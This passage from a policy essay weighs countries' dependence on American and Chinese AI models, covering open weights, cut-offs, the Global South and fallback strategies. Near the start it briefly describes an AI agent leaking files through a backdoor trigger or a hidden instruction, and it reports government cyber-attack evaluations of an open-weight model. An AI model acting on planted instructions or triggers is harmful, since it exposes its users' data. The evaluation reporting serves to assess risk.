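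The risk of a leak comes from the software that runs the model and from what its owner lets it do, since the weights can't contact Beijing by themselves. Some downloads include program code that the owner has to trust, and an agent with access to email and the internet could leak files if a trigger or a criminal's hidden instruction caused it to. A model on a computer with no outside connection can't send anything out. For the hospital, a model that only summarises records on a closed network is much safer than one that can also send messages.

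### What the British and American testers learned about Kimi K3

A week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, government testers published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which measured how well the model could attack computers. The assessment did not look for backdoors, test for censorship or examine what happens to users' data.

In one test, models had to build a working attack from each of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, ahead of the previous best open-weight model, China's GLM-5.2, at 24 per cent. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, whereas the strongest closed models often did.

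The other test simulated a company network with about twenty machines. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about twenty hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the best American models to step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models did so in six and seven.

UK AISI and CAISI caution that the simulated network had no active defenders, that they gave the model its initial access, and that they had to limit their tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted. Ordinary customers of the American models would also get less help with an attack than the testers did, because those models' safeguards would be on.

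A savings bank in Peru can use Kimi K3 to look for weaknesses in its own network without permission from Moonshot or the Chinese or US government. Criminals can also use it to look for weaknesses in the bank's network, and if they run the weights themselves, no provider can notice the attack and close their account. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that the model could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own once somebody gave it initial access.

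### Could the releases stop?

Beijing has already used export rules to keep AI technology in China. In 2020, while Washington was trying to force the sale of TikTok, China added personalised recommendation technology to its list of restricted exports, which gave it a say in any sale. It could add the weights of advanced models to the same list. Article 26 of the Data Security Law also allows China to retaliate against countries that discriminate against its data technology, which could one day include those that ban DeepSeek.

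Woodward and Rogoyski cite analysts who think Beijing could reconsider open releases if, for example, someone used Chinese models to attack Chinese interests. Kimi K3's results make such an attack easier to imagine. Companies may also stop releasing models openly for commercial reasons, since they can't charge for a copy that customers run themselves.

The signs in 2026 were mixed, but they didn't amount to a retreat from open releases. Alibaba had already kept its largest model, Qwen3-Max, closed in September 2025 while it continued to publish smaller ones. In January 2026, China's commerce ministry began examining whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders, complied with its export controls. But Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, a much stronger model than any it had released before. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network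 attack* reports that Moonshot used a custom licence that still lets others run the model on their own machines. Official Chinese policy encouraged open releases, which had won Chinese companies many users abroad.

Copies that people already had would keep working after a halt, but they would fall behind quickly. CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025. By June 2026, GLM-5.2 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking, and Kimi K3 overtook it the following month. A hospital could still summarise records with a two-year-old model, but it would be defending its network against attackers with newer tools.

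So far, when foreigners have lost access to DeepSeek, their own regulators or employers have cut it off, not Beijing. That counts in China's favour, but it is weak evidence of how Beijing would behave in a crisis, because foreigners have depended much less on Chinese AI than on American AI, so Beijing has had less leverage to exploit than Washington.

### The three options compared

| Power | Hosted US model | Hosted Chinese model | Chinese weights run locally |
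|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | Washington did this in June 2026, and the company can too | Beijing or the company could do it; no known case of Beijing doing so | Nobody abroad can withdraw the copy, but new versions may stop |
| Surveillance | Legal, with some review by courts | Legal, with little chance for the company to refuse | None, unless other software or an agent sends data out |
| Shaping | The developer can change the model at any time | The same, plus state censorship and the company's filter | Much of the censorship remains, but the owner can test and retrain the model |
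| Head start | Largest, because the best models and findings are American | Smaller in hacking, on the July 2026 results | The owner gets the model late, at the same time as attackers |

Chinese rules also give the government early notice of security flaws. Since 2021, makers of network products have had to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days. The rules also forbid people to give details of unpublished flaws to anyone abroad except the product's maker. If a Chinese AI model found a serious flaw in Chinese equipment that a Peruvian bank uses, Beijing could learn of it well before the bank.

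A hosted Chinese model generally protects users no better than a hosted American one against surveillance or being cut off. It mainly suits people who have more to fear from Washington than from Beijing, or who, like the Nairobi bureau, might want a second supplier. A European ministry preparing for tariff talks with Washington could use a Chinese service to keep its negotiating limits from the Americans, but it would be revealing them to China, with which it also has trade disputes.

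Running the weights locally protects that ministry much better, and most of that protection doesn't depend on the model being Chinese. The ministry could also run an open-weight model from France's Mistral or an American one such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, and avoid Chinese censorship. That model would probably be somewhat weaker, since Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models.

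## How does the choice look from the Global South?

For the translation bureau in Nairobi, a weaker but much cheaper model may be the better choice. The Global South is a loose name for the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. The term often also covers the rich Gulf states, which can afford computing power that Kenya can't. These countries don't have a common position on AI, and within each, governments, businesses and citizens often want different things.

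### Why the weighing differs

AI companies mostly set their prices in dollars. A ChatGPT Plus subscription costs $20 a month, which was about 9,000 naira in early 2023 and about 30,000 in 2025, after Nigeria's currency lost two-thirds of its value. The Nigerian minimum wage is 70,000 naira a month. Companies do cut prices for markets they want. OpenAI, for example, introduced a plan for under $5 in India in August 2025 and made it free for a year that November.

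Language adds to the cost. Developers who build on a hosted model usually pay per token, and Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues found in 2023 that the same passage could need up to fifteen times as many tokens in one language as in another. Newer models have narrowed the gap. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, needed about a third as many tokens as its predecessor for a sample of Hindi. But answers still tend to be worse in languages with little text online, such as Hausa.

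Running a downloaded model domestically takes hardware and steady electricity. Researchers at Oxford University found in 2025 that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI. Poorer countries also have less bargaining power with foreign companies. Nigeria's competition authority fined Meta $220 million in 2024 over its handling of Nigerians' data. After a tribunal upheld the fine, Meta said in court papers that it might have to shut down Facebook and Instagram in the country. It kept both services running, but that threat would have been much harder to make to the EU.

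Partly for these reasons, people in the Global South are less likely to use AI. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that about 14 per cent of working-age people there used it, compared with 25 per cent in richer countries. People who have never had access to AI have less reason to worry that a foreign government or company will cut them off.

### Data colonialism and the cost of exclusion

Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias make the best-known argument against accepting this dependence in *The Costs of Connection* (2019). They argue that technology companies take data from people's lives much as colonial powers took land and minerals. In their account, the companies treat everyday life as a raw material that is free to whoever collects it, and get formal consent through terms of service that few people read. They compare these terms to the *Requerimiento*, a demand for submission that Spanish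 conquerors read aloud in Spanish to people who didn't understand it. The companies then process the data elsewhere, keep most of the profit and sell the resulting services back to the people the data came from.

In 2023, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had paid a contractor, Sama, $12.50 an hour for Kenyan workers to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, so that ChatGPT could learn to avoid such material. The workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. The same year, Kenya suspended Worldcoin. The project, co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, had given people about $50 in cryptocurrency in exchange for scans of their irises. In 2025, a Kenyan court ordered Worldcoin to delete the scans.

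The comparison with colonialism has weaknesses. Copying a Kenyan's data doesn't deprive her of it the way a settler deprived her family of their land, and the company doing the copying doesn't use an army. Couldry and Mejias accept that the violence is missing but argue that the taking is what matters. They also say that companies take data from people in rich countries in the same way. If so, their argument is a complaint about the whole industry and doesn't explain why Kenyans have a stronger claim than Danes. The Sama case suggests that their claim is stronger because poorer countries get less of the money and do more of the unpleasant work.

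The usual reply is that being left out would be worse. In 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, published a study of nearly 40,000 patient visits. Clinicians who had an AI assistant checking their work made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those who didn't. In a World Bank trial in Nigeria's Edo State, pupils who used a Microsoft chatbot after school for six weeks, with a teacher's guidance, scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than pupils who didn't take part, a large effect for such a short programme.

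OpenAI had an interest in the first result, but both results suggest that refusing foreign AI would do real harm. They don't justify every term on which companies supply it, and the people who helped train a model that can benefit Kenyan patients still deserve better pay.

### India

India has the strongest case for building its own models. It has a large market and many engineers, and in Pew's survey Indians trusted their own government to regulate AI more than people in any other country trusted theirs. The government launched the IndiaAI Mission in 2024 with a budget of 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.1 billion). By June 2026 it had made more than 38,000 AI chips available, according to Kumar's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*. The Indian company Sarvam trained a model with the mission's support and presented it at the international AI summit India hosted in February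 2026. The model has 105 billion weights, less than a twentieth as many as China's Kimi K3.

India also joined the American-led Pax Silica alliance at that summit, but Washington's June order didn't exempt it. The day after the order, Tejasvi Surya, a ruling-party member of parliament, said there was "simply no alternative to building sovereign AI capability", as Prokerala's *US AI curbs show need for India's sovereign AI* (2026) reports. Sridhar Vembu, founder of the Indian software company Zoho, called technology "the ultimate weapon", according to Business Today's *'Ultimate weapon...': Sridhar Vembu urges India to build sovereign AI* (2026). He has a commercial interest, since Zoho competes with American companies. Other Indian technology leaders were calmer, telling The Hindu BusinessLine in *Tech experts pitch for Sovereign AI as US blocks access* (2026) that the order had no direct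 impact yet but that businesses should treat it as a warning.

India is Anthropic's second-largest market, according to *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026). The article describes a proposal for a fund of 500 billion rupees a year, nearly five times the whole IndiaAI budget, as well as calls to use open-source and Chinese models instead. The government asked its policy institute, Niti Aayog, to find the gaps in its AI strategy.

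Indian officials made a more modest request in Washington. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's IT ministry, said on 25 June that if India was to use American models in public services, "we can't have abrupt cutoffs". *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI, says the Americans told him that access would not be an issue for "trusted partners". Both models were still unavailable to Indians at the time. Five days later, Indian government sources told ANI that the US government wanted some restrictions in place before new models spread widely, according to *US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks* (2026). The American assurance has some value, but it was oral and came from the government that had just cut India off, so India would be unwise to rely on it when building hospital systems.

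A national model wouldn't necessarily protect Indians from their own government. The campaign group Access Now counted 84 internet shutdowns in India in 2024, more than in any other democracy. Someone in Kashmir who has lost internet access on the central government's orders may not trust Indian control of AI more than American control.

### Brazil

Brazil was worried about the United States before frontier AI was cut off. In July 2025, Washington sanctioned Alexandre de Moraes, the Supreme Court judge overseeing former president Jair Bolsonaro's trial, under the Magnitsky Act, a law meant for human rights abusers and corrupt officials. Brazilian banks with international business had to weigh American sanctions against Brazilian law. The United States lifted the sanctions in December 2025, but Capital Digital, a Brazilian technology news site, asks in *Soberania digital* what Brazil would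 do if Washington used its laws to demand government data.

Two Brazilian state companies, Serpro and Dataprev, run the country's Government Cloud in Brazilian data centres, using technology from suppliers such as Amazon, Google, Oracle and China's Huawei. Brazil's federal audit court examined the system and found weaknesses in sovereignty and continuity of service. Amazon's equipment, for example, relies on components outside the data centre for some management functions. Serpro replies that Brazilian law governs its systems and that its suppliers have no direct access to protected data.

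President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva made independence from China and the United States a theme of his 2026 re-election campaign. In August, he said Brazil was ready to compete with itself, not with either of them (Correio do Povo's *Lula sobre IA*). In September, he said he didn't want to depend on either country and wanted AI in Portuguese (Jornal de Brasília's *Lula*, 2026).

His officials have a narrower goal. Queiroz (2026), in *Governo troca autossuficiência por controle de dependências na Nuvem Brasileira*, reports that they have given up on an entirely national cloud. The planned Brazilian Cloud would let Brazilian teams maintain and develop the software, but most of the hardware would still be foreign. Engineers would test a supplier's product by installing it in a laboratory, cutting its international connection and checking whether log-ins, databases, backups and other functions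 kept working. The government hasn't set a minimum score, because a high one might exclude every supplier and a low one would achieve little.

This is a sensible definition of sovereignty for a country in Brazil's position, though it has awkward results. On 15 November, Lula warned in a speech prepared for a summit in Manila that the concentration of technological power threatened societies. Eleven days earlier, Dataprev had opened a scheme that limits some future software and AI contracts to companies accredited by six foreign suppliers, including Amazon, Google and Huawei. Capital Digital's *Lula critica poder das big techs* points out that this could shut out Brazilian developers with their own technology. In December, the audit court let Serpro go ahead with a "sovereign AI" platform, worth an estimated 31.4 million reais over five years, in partnership with the Brazilian arm of MeetKai,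 a Californian company (Queiroz 2026, *TCU libera acordo do Serpro com a MeetKai para IA soberana*).

Brazilians on the left and right reacted to the June cut-off in similar terms. Degaut and Cademartori (2026) called it the digital equivalent of an embargo in *Acesso à IA é a nova expressão da soberania mundial*, published in a conservative newspaper. They want "cognitive sovereignty", meaning reliable access to advanced AI, which they say doesn't require Brazil to make every chip or the best models itself. On the left, Revista Opera's *A geopolítica da IA e o projeto de dominação dos EUA* (2026) calls for public AI infrastructure to end American "digital colonisation". Under the first position, a Brazilian ministry could keep buying American models if it had a fallback, while the second treats buying them as part of the problem.

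### Kenya and Nigeria

Kenya's national AI strategy, published in March 2025, calls for local data centres, better access to Kenyan data and models that suit Kenyan needs. The data centres will be hard to power. In 2024, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a $1 billion geothermal-powered data centre in Kenya that would eventually need a gigawatt, while the whole country's peak demand is only about 2.4 gigawatts. The centre had not opened by early 2026.

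Kenyan courts have given the country some leverage over foreign companies. In 2024, the Court of Appeal ruled that content moderators could sue Meta in Kenya, although Meta argued that it didn't operate there. Kenyan workers may therefore have a better chance against a foreign company than their government has against the US government.

Nigeria has put more emphasis on language. In September 2025, its government released N-ATLaS, an open model for Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Nigerian-accented English. A Nigerian company trained it by adapting Llama, Meta's open-weight model. This cost far less than training a model from scratch, but it means the next version depends on someone continuing to publish good weights.

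Most Nigerians told Pew that they trusted both the US and China on AI, so they may worry less about foreign control than their government's policy suggests. Someone who wants a chatbot that understands Hausa may not care whether a Nigerian company makes it.

### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE has more bargaining power than any of these countries because it has cheap energy, land and plenty of money. Microsoft estimates that 64 per cent of its working-age population uses AI, the highest share of any country. In May 2025, the UAE agreed with the Trump administration to build a campus of American-designed AI data centres in Abu Dhabi that would eventually use five gigawatts of power. G42 is building the first one-gigawatt section, which OpenAI and Oracle will operate.

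The UAE made several concessions for this. G42 had already removed Huawei's equipment from its systems to win an investment from Microsoft in 2024. The UAE also promised to invest in data centres in the United States on a similar scale. The US government still decides how many chips the UAE may buy. In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips for G42 and up to the same number for Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company.

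Hosting the computers gives the UAE jobs and revenue. It also gives the UAE some influence, because American companies would lose a lot if the relationship broke down, but it doesn't give the UAE control of the models. Hosting also carries physical risks, as when drones damaged Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain in March 2026, during the war with Iran.

The UAE has kept some independence by publishing its own open-weight models. Its researchers built one of these, K2 Think, on Alibaba's Qwen, so the country uses Chinese research as well as hosting American computing. Few poorer countries could afford to do both on this scale.

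### Who uses Chinese models, and why

Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 17 per cent of downloads worldwide in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American ones, according to researchers at MIT and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Download counts don't show where or whether people use a model.

Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek had 56 per cent of the chatbot market in Belarus, 49 per cent in Cuba, 43 per cent in Russia, and between a tenth and a fifth in Ethiopia and Zimbabwe. It also estimated that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. Microsoft is a competitor with an interest in drawing attention to DeepSeek's growth, but the pattern is plausible. OpenAI and Anthropic don't serve Belarus, Cuba or Russia, so part of China's success there results from American companies' own restrictions.

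These figures mostly concern DeepSeek's hosted service rather than downloaded weights. India treats the two differently. Its finance ministry told staff in January 2025 not to use DeepSeek or ChatGPT on office computers, while its IT minister planned to host DeepSeek's model on Indian servers.

Price is the most common explanation for the popularity of Chinese models. In late 2025, DeepSeek charged 42 cents for a million tokens of output, while OpenAI charged $10 for GPT-5. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words of English, so the Nairobi bureau would save less than $10 on that much text, which is hardly enough to justify using a worse translator. But a ministry answering millions of citizens' questions might be able to offer the service only at the lower price.

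Developers also choose Chinese models because they can adapt them. The Ugandan non-profit Sunbird AI used Qwen to build a model that covers 31 Ugandan languages. Singapore's national programme for Southeast Asian languages, which had used American models, released a version built on Qwen in November 2025, citing Qwen's training in many languages. An open licence matters as much as quality, because a developer can't retrain a closed model's weights for Luganda. Developers can choose a Chinese model for any of these reasons without trusting the Chinese government.

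### What Washington and Beijing offer

In July 2025, President Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program to spread American technology and reduce other countries' dependence on America's adversaries. Groups of American companies propose complete packages of chips, data centres, models, security and applications, and say who would own and operate them. If the Commerce Department approves a package, the companies can seek government help such as loans, guarantees and insurance. This is a serious offer for a country that needs a data centre but can't pay for it all at once, and it includes access to the best models.

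But the packages must comply with American export controls, which the Commerce Department also enforces. The same department that would help a Kenyan hospital buy American AI cut off foreigners in June 2026, so a buyer would have good reason to ask for a contract clause on what happens to its service in the next emergency.

China's offer is looser, partly because countries can use its companies' open-weight models without any agreement with Beijing. China also offers training for officials from developing countries. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed an international AI organisation.

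Chinese infrastructure comes on less generous terms. In 2019, Kenya agreed to have Huawei build a data centre at Konza, a planned technology city near Nairobi, as part of a package worth about $170 million involving Chinese loans. The public often can't see the conditions of such loans. Researchers led by Anna Gelpern examined 100 Chinese loan contracts in 2021 and found confidentiality clauses in every one signed since 2014.

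Countries can't always combine the American and Chinese offers. In May 2025, the US Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could breach American export controls. A week later, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that her country would install 3,000 of them, then withdrew the statement the next day. Downloaded Chinese model weights have so far caused fewer such problems, which is another reason for a small country to prefer them to Chinese chips.

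### The comparison with oil

Many of these offers promise a country "sovereignty". *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) warns that companies selling sovereign clouds and "AI factories" get to decide what the word means. It uses the political scientist Stephen Krasner's four kinds of sovereignty: control over what crosses the border, effective authority at home, freedom from outside authority, and recognition by other states. An American-run data centre in Abu Dhabi can keep data in the UAE while American officials keep some authority over what happens in the centre.

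Yew and colleagues compare this with American and British oil companies in the twentieth-century Middle East. In both cases, companies linked their product to national progress, and governments gave them a large say over something the governments considered vital. Concession agreements gave the oil companies exclusive rights to large areas of land. Iran's first major concession, in 1901, covered most of the country for sixty years in return for 16 per cent of the profits. When Iran nationalised its oil in 1951, it had the wells but few of the engineers, tankers and customers it needed, and a British-led boycott nearly ended its exports. Two years later, Britain and the United States helped overthrow its prime minister.

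The comparison usefully separates owning a technology from being able to run it. Yew and colleagues recommend measuring how much technology a supplier passes on and tracing where data go. For example, Brazil could ask how much of a platform its own engineers could run after five years.

Yew and colleagues also acknowledge that oil companies came to buy a resource the host country had, while AI companies come to sell one. They reply that AI companies may still extract value from their customers. That is true of some companies, but the argument then depends on what the customer has to offer. It fits the UAE, which has energy and money, much better than the bureau in Nairobi.

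The difference also makes dependence on foreign AI harder to escape than dependence on foreign oil companies. Oil fields like Iran's stayed valuable for decades, so producing countries could wait, learn the business and eventually take control. A government that seized an American data centre would get chips that become outdated within a few years, and it would have no right to the next model.

### A model of how much to own

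In *Sovereign AI*, Singh and Sengupta (2025) ask how a government should divide a limited budget. They split AI sovereignty into data, computing, control of models, and norms (fitting AI to local languages and values). Both work for the consultancy Accenture but write in a personal capacity.

In their equations, spending *x* on data, computing or norms gives a capacity of 1 − *e*<sup>−*ax*</sup>, where *a* measures how well the country turns money into results. The first rupee therefore helps more than the hundredth. Control of models depends on direct spending in the same way, but also gets a bonus proportional to data capacity multiplied by computing capacity. For a country with capacities of 0.8 for data and 0.2 for computing, the product is 0.16, while for one with 0.5 for each it is 0.25. The bonus therefore favours balanced investment over a large stock of data with no machines to train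 on.

The government then maximises

*W* = *αS* + (1 − *α*)*G*(*O*) − *λP*(*O*)

Here, *S* is the weighted average of the four capacities, and *O* is openness to foreign technology, from 0 (complete isolation) to 1. *G* is the benefit of openness, *P* is the exposure it brings, *α* is how much the government values sovereignty, and *λ* is how much it fears exposure. The solution is for the government to spend so that the last rupee in each of the four areas adds equally to sovereignty, and to open up until a little more openness would add as much risk as benefit.

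Singh and Sengupta take the benefit to be *g* ln(1 + *kO*), which rises more slowly as openness increases, and the exposure to be *pO*, which rises steadily. The best level of openness is then

*O* = (1 − *α*)*g*/(*λp*) − 1/*k*

With illustrative values of *α* = 0.5, *g* = 1, *k* = 4 and *λp* = 0.5, the answer is 0.75. If the government fears exposure twice as much, the answer falls to 0.25. A shock like the June cut-off could therefore justify a large change in policy, but only if it gives the government good reason to double its estimate of the risk.

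Singh and Sengupta conclude that India has a reasonable foothold in data, computing and norms but weaker control of models. They recommend that India invest in data and computing together, and manage models throughout their use because updates can bring back foreign dependence. They still recommend partial openness with safeguards for Saudi Arabia and the UAE, although both have more money and value sovereignty highly. These conclusions depend on how much weight someone chooses to give each factor in their analytical model, so the model is more useful for identifying the decisions a government faces than for making them.

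The best level of openness in the formula also doesn't depend on what the country has already built, so it is the same for a government with a working fallback as for one without. This omission matters a great deal for dependence on frontier AI, because in practice a government with a fallback can use foreign models much more freely. Losing them would do it less harm.

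## Can dependent countries protect themselves, and at what price?

A government can buy a working fallback for far less than the cost of a frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that it would cost a country tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars to run capable models on its own machines for government and critical infrastructure. Training a frontier model costs billions, and the cost rises every year. They conclude that states with little AI capability can control the models they run, but can't realistically train models that keep pace with the leaders.

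The recommended protections are negotiated access, national computers running open-weight models, shared regional facilities, skilled people and ordinary cybersecurity. A country needs more than one of these, because none that it can afford reduces all four powers of a foreign government or company that controls frontier AI.

### "Sovereign clouds" from American companies

American cloud companies sell European governments "sovereign" versions of their services, with data centres in Europe and European staff. Amazon opened its version in the German state of Brandenburg in January 2026. In a stricter version, a European company runs the data centre and licenses the American software. Two French ventures work this way, Bleu with Microsoft's software and S3NS with Google's.

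Products marketed as sovereign mainly protect against surveillance, and those from US companies do so only partly. According to Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*, the European Commission wrote in June 2026 that sovereign offerings from US companies "do not address the core sovereignty issues", because foreign law still applies to the provider and the service could still be disrupted. Encryption with keys that only the customer holds helps more, but mainly for stored files.

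Neither version protects a hospital from losing a closed frontier model. In June 2026, businesses that used Anthropic's models through the big cloud platforms lost them when everyone else did, because the order bound the developer regardless of platform. A cloud run by a French company could keep the hospital's files and open-weight models available, but it couldn't replace a model the developer had withdrawn. The company would also eventually need software updates from its American licensor.

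National data centres also offer limited protection. According to the CNAS index, which Woodward and Rogoyski cite, about 70 per cent of the national AI projects it tracks have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. The index concludes that countries building data centres to avoid relying on American cloud providers mostly end up relying on other American technology, such as chips.

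### Open weights on national machines

Running a downloaded model within its own borders protects a country much better against being cut off or spied on. A government can afford the hardware for one installation. Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked AI chips to run Kimi K3. At a typical price for advanced chips of $30,000 to $40,000 each, these would cost about $2 million to $2.6 million. A ministry serving a whole country would need many such installations, as well as electricity, buildings and engineers.

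Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store the weights of open-weight models themselves and buy enough computing power to run them, because a company that hosts such a model can withdraw its service as easily as the maker of a closed one. They want critical organisations to have two suppliers, preferably under different governments, plus an open-weight fallback, and to practise switching between them. A hospital that uses an American model could disconnect it at a quiet time and check whether its drug warnings still work. Without such tests, the hospital might not discover until a real cut-off that its software works with only one company's model.

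Washington could make this fallback harder to use, even though it can't delete anyone's copy. In July 2026, after reports that the US government was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, an association of start-ups urged the government to regulate the use of models rather than their publication. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. OpenAI and Anthropic argued the opposite. If Washington barred American clouds from hosting Chinese models, a country that rents its computing power from those clouds would lose its fallback along with its main supplier.

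The US government itself follows similar advice. In a June 2026 memorandum, it told its national security agencies to use commercial or open-source models from several suppliers and to keep operational control of their systems.

As with the hospital's downloaded model, a local copy does less about shaping and the head start.

### National and European models

The cheapest way to make a national model is to adapt an open-weight one to local languages and needs. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost in single-digit millions of dollars per model. Adapting a model reduces the original developer's power to shape its answers, at least on subjects the new training covers, and gives Hausa or Luganda speakers a model in their own language, which the market may never provide.

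Training a good model from scratch is also becoming cheaper for countries willing to stay behind the leading models. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 could cost less than ten million in 2026.

Keeping up with the newest frontier models costs far more. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and draws 130 to 180 megawatts. Britain's national AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, draws about five megawatts. British companies are using it to build an open-weight national model, but official documents don't say that Britain is trying to match the most advanced models.

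Woodward and Rogoyski cite projections that training a frontier model will cost $1 billion to $3 billion by late 2027. A newcomer would also need scarce researchers and the know-how that leading developers have built up, which money alone can't buy.

France's Mistral is the best-known European developer. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion, including €1.3 billion from the Dutch chip-machine maker ASML. In May 2026, Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round, more than thirty times as much. Mistral has since focused more on industry and taken over the Austrian company Emmi AI, according to Industriemagazin's *Mistral AI*. In The Recursive's *Back Europe's AI frontrunners and create a pull effect for everyone else*, the German AI specialist Andreas Liebl estimates that European models trail the leading ones by about a year in general ability.

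Germany's Aleph Alpha, another European developer, released Kolibri, an open-weight model for German and English, on 3 October 2026. Hoeijmakers (2026), in *Kolibri and Europe’s Emerging Industrial AI Ecosystem*, finds the research, industrial funding and cloud services around the model more interesting than the model. The researchers Cyron and Jitsev, in *Why we in Germany and Europe need to build our own open, frontier models*, want Europe to be more ambitious and compete at the frontier.

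European models still need foreign chips. DW's *Germany bets on industrial AI to rival US and China* (2026) reports that Germany opened an Industrial AI Cloud in Munich in February 2026 to reduce its reliance on American providers. The cloud runs on Nvidia's chips. In October, the German government also signed a declaration with Nvidia on developing AI models for industry, according to Daws's *Germany and NVIDIA sign industrial AI declaration in Berlin* (2026).

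Austria reportedly suggested that the EU try to attract Anthropic to Europe. *You Can’t Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty* (Toma, 2026) points out that the company would still depend on American chips and cloud providers after it moved, so Washington would keep much of its leverage.

### Galileo and the case for pooling

Europe has built its own version of an American system before, when it developed Galileo as an alternative to GPS. The US military degraded the civilian GPS signal until May 2000, and errors could reach about 100 metres. Washington had not cut Europe off, but it still could, and European governments did not want to depend on its goodwill. They approved Galileo in 2002 despite American objections. Russia revived its own system, GLONASS, and China built BeiDou. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost of the three systems at tens of billions of dollars.

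Galileo began offering services in December 2016 and now works alongside GPS in most new phones. When it failed for about a week in July 2019, those phones could still use GPS. Having both systems therefore protects Europeans from accidental outages as well as from the US government restricting GPS.

Woodward and Rogoyski think assurances are even less credible for AI than for GPS, because the models belong to private companies with duties to shareholders and creditors. Galileo helps explain why Europe might want its own frontier AI, but it is a weaker guide to how Europe could get it. Europeans could wait fourteen years for Galileo because a satellite position was as useful in 2016 as in 2002, but an AI model that arrives two years late is no longer at the frontier. Europe could also build the satellites itself, but it can't make advanced AI chips.

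A country that pools resources with others can also lose access to what it helped fund. Britain helped pay for Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, but lost access to its encrypted service for governments when it left the EU. It considered building its own system, at an estimated £3 billion to £5 billion, but dropped the plan in 2020. A country joining a shared AI project should settle in advance what happens if it leaves or quarrels with the other members.

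In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht (2026), a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, estimates that a competitive frontier model would cost about $500 billion over four years, plus $100 billion for every six months of delay. His ideal group to build one is the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Korea and Japan. They could afford it, since the annual cost would be roughly 0.4 per cent of their combined output.

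Leicht still doubts the project will happen. Finance ministries would have to pay for it with no clear way to earn the money back. It would need about three million advanced chips, and its programmers would want American coding tools. Washington could withhold both, or retaliate on tariffs or intelligence sharing. Leicht's answer is to start the project with a threat to withhold things American companies need, such as ASML's machines and South Korean memory chips, even though the project is meant to reduce the risk of a cut-off.

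Smaller forms of pooling are more realistic. EU countries already share supercomputers through a joint programme, and in 2026 India got a UAE-funded supercomputer that uses American chips. Five small African countries could share a $100 million facility for $20 million each. Four of them would then have their data in a neighbouring country, so the group would need rules on who can read the data and who gets computing time when it runs short.

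### Guarantees of access

Woodward and Rogoyski want dependent countries to negotiate for published criteria for any restriction, consultation beforehand, exceptions for allies and remedies if access ends. Countries already make comparable agreements for energy and defence supplies. Such a guarantee would cost little money, but the US government might want something in return, such as limits on Chinese technology. A political commitment may not secure guaranteed access, however. The EU signed Pax Silica without getting it.

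Leicht prefers that countries make deals with companies. A country would offer to get a large data centre built quickly, and in return the company would promise to sell its models there whenever it sold them in the United States. In an interview published by 80,000 Hours, he suggests one gigawatt within one to two years. If Washington later tried to cut the country off, the company would have reason to lobby against it because billions of dollars would be at stake.

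A data centre of that size running continuously would use about 8.8 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, roughly as much as 2.5 million European homes. It would take more than a third of Kenya's peak power supply. This kind of bargain therefore suits Norway or Canada much better than most poor countries.

The Belgian writer Caudron, in *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, argues that the guarantee can't hold, because an American company must obey American law wherever its computers are. A contract indeed can't override an export order, but Leicht's deal also gives the company a reason to oppose the order. Its opposition could shorten a cut-off or win an exception, though it would have done little for anyone on the evening of 12 June, when Anthropic obeyed within hours.

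Countries could bargain harder together. *The Future's Not Set*, by guywj, cites a proposal by the investor Judith Dada that countries combine their strengths, including Dutch chip machines, South Korean memory, Japanese equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British security expertise. Nobody has tried this yet, and the countries involved would have to keep their promises to one another even when Washington offered one of them a better deal. Chatham House more modestly advises individual countries to invest in one or two specialised strengths and trade them for long-term access.

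### Rules on AI at home

A country without a frontier developer can still regulate how people use foreign models within its borders. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of twenty such jurisdictions, including the EU, in four areas: assessing major risks, testing models, banning dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen had rules or guidance in at least three of these areas, but only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required developers to have their models evaluated.

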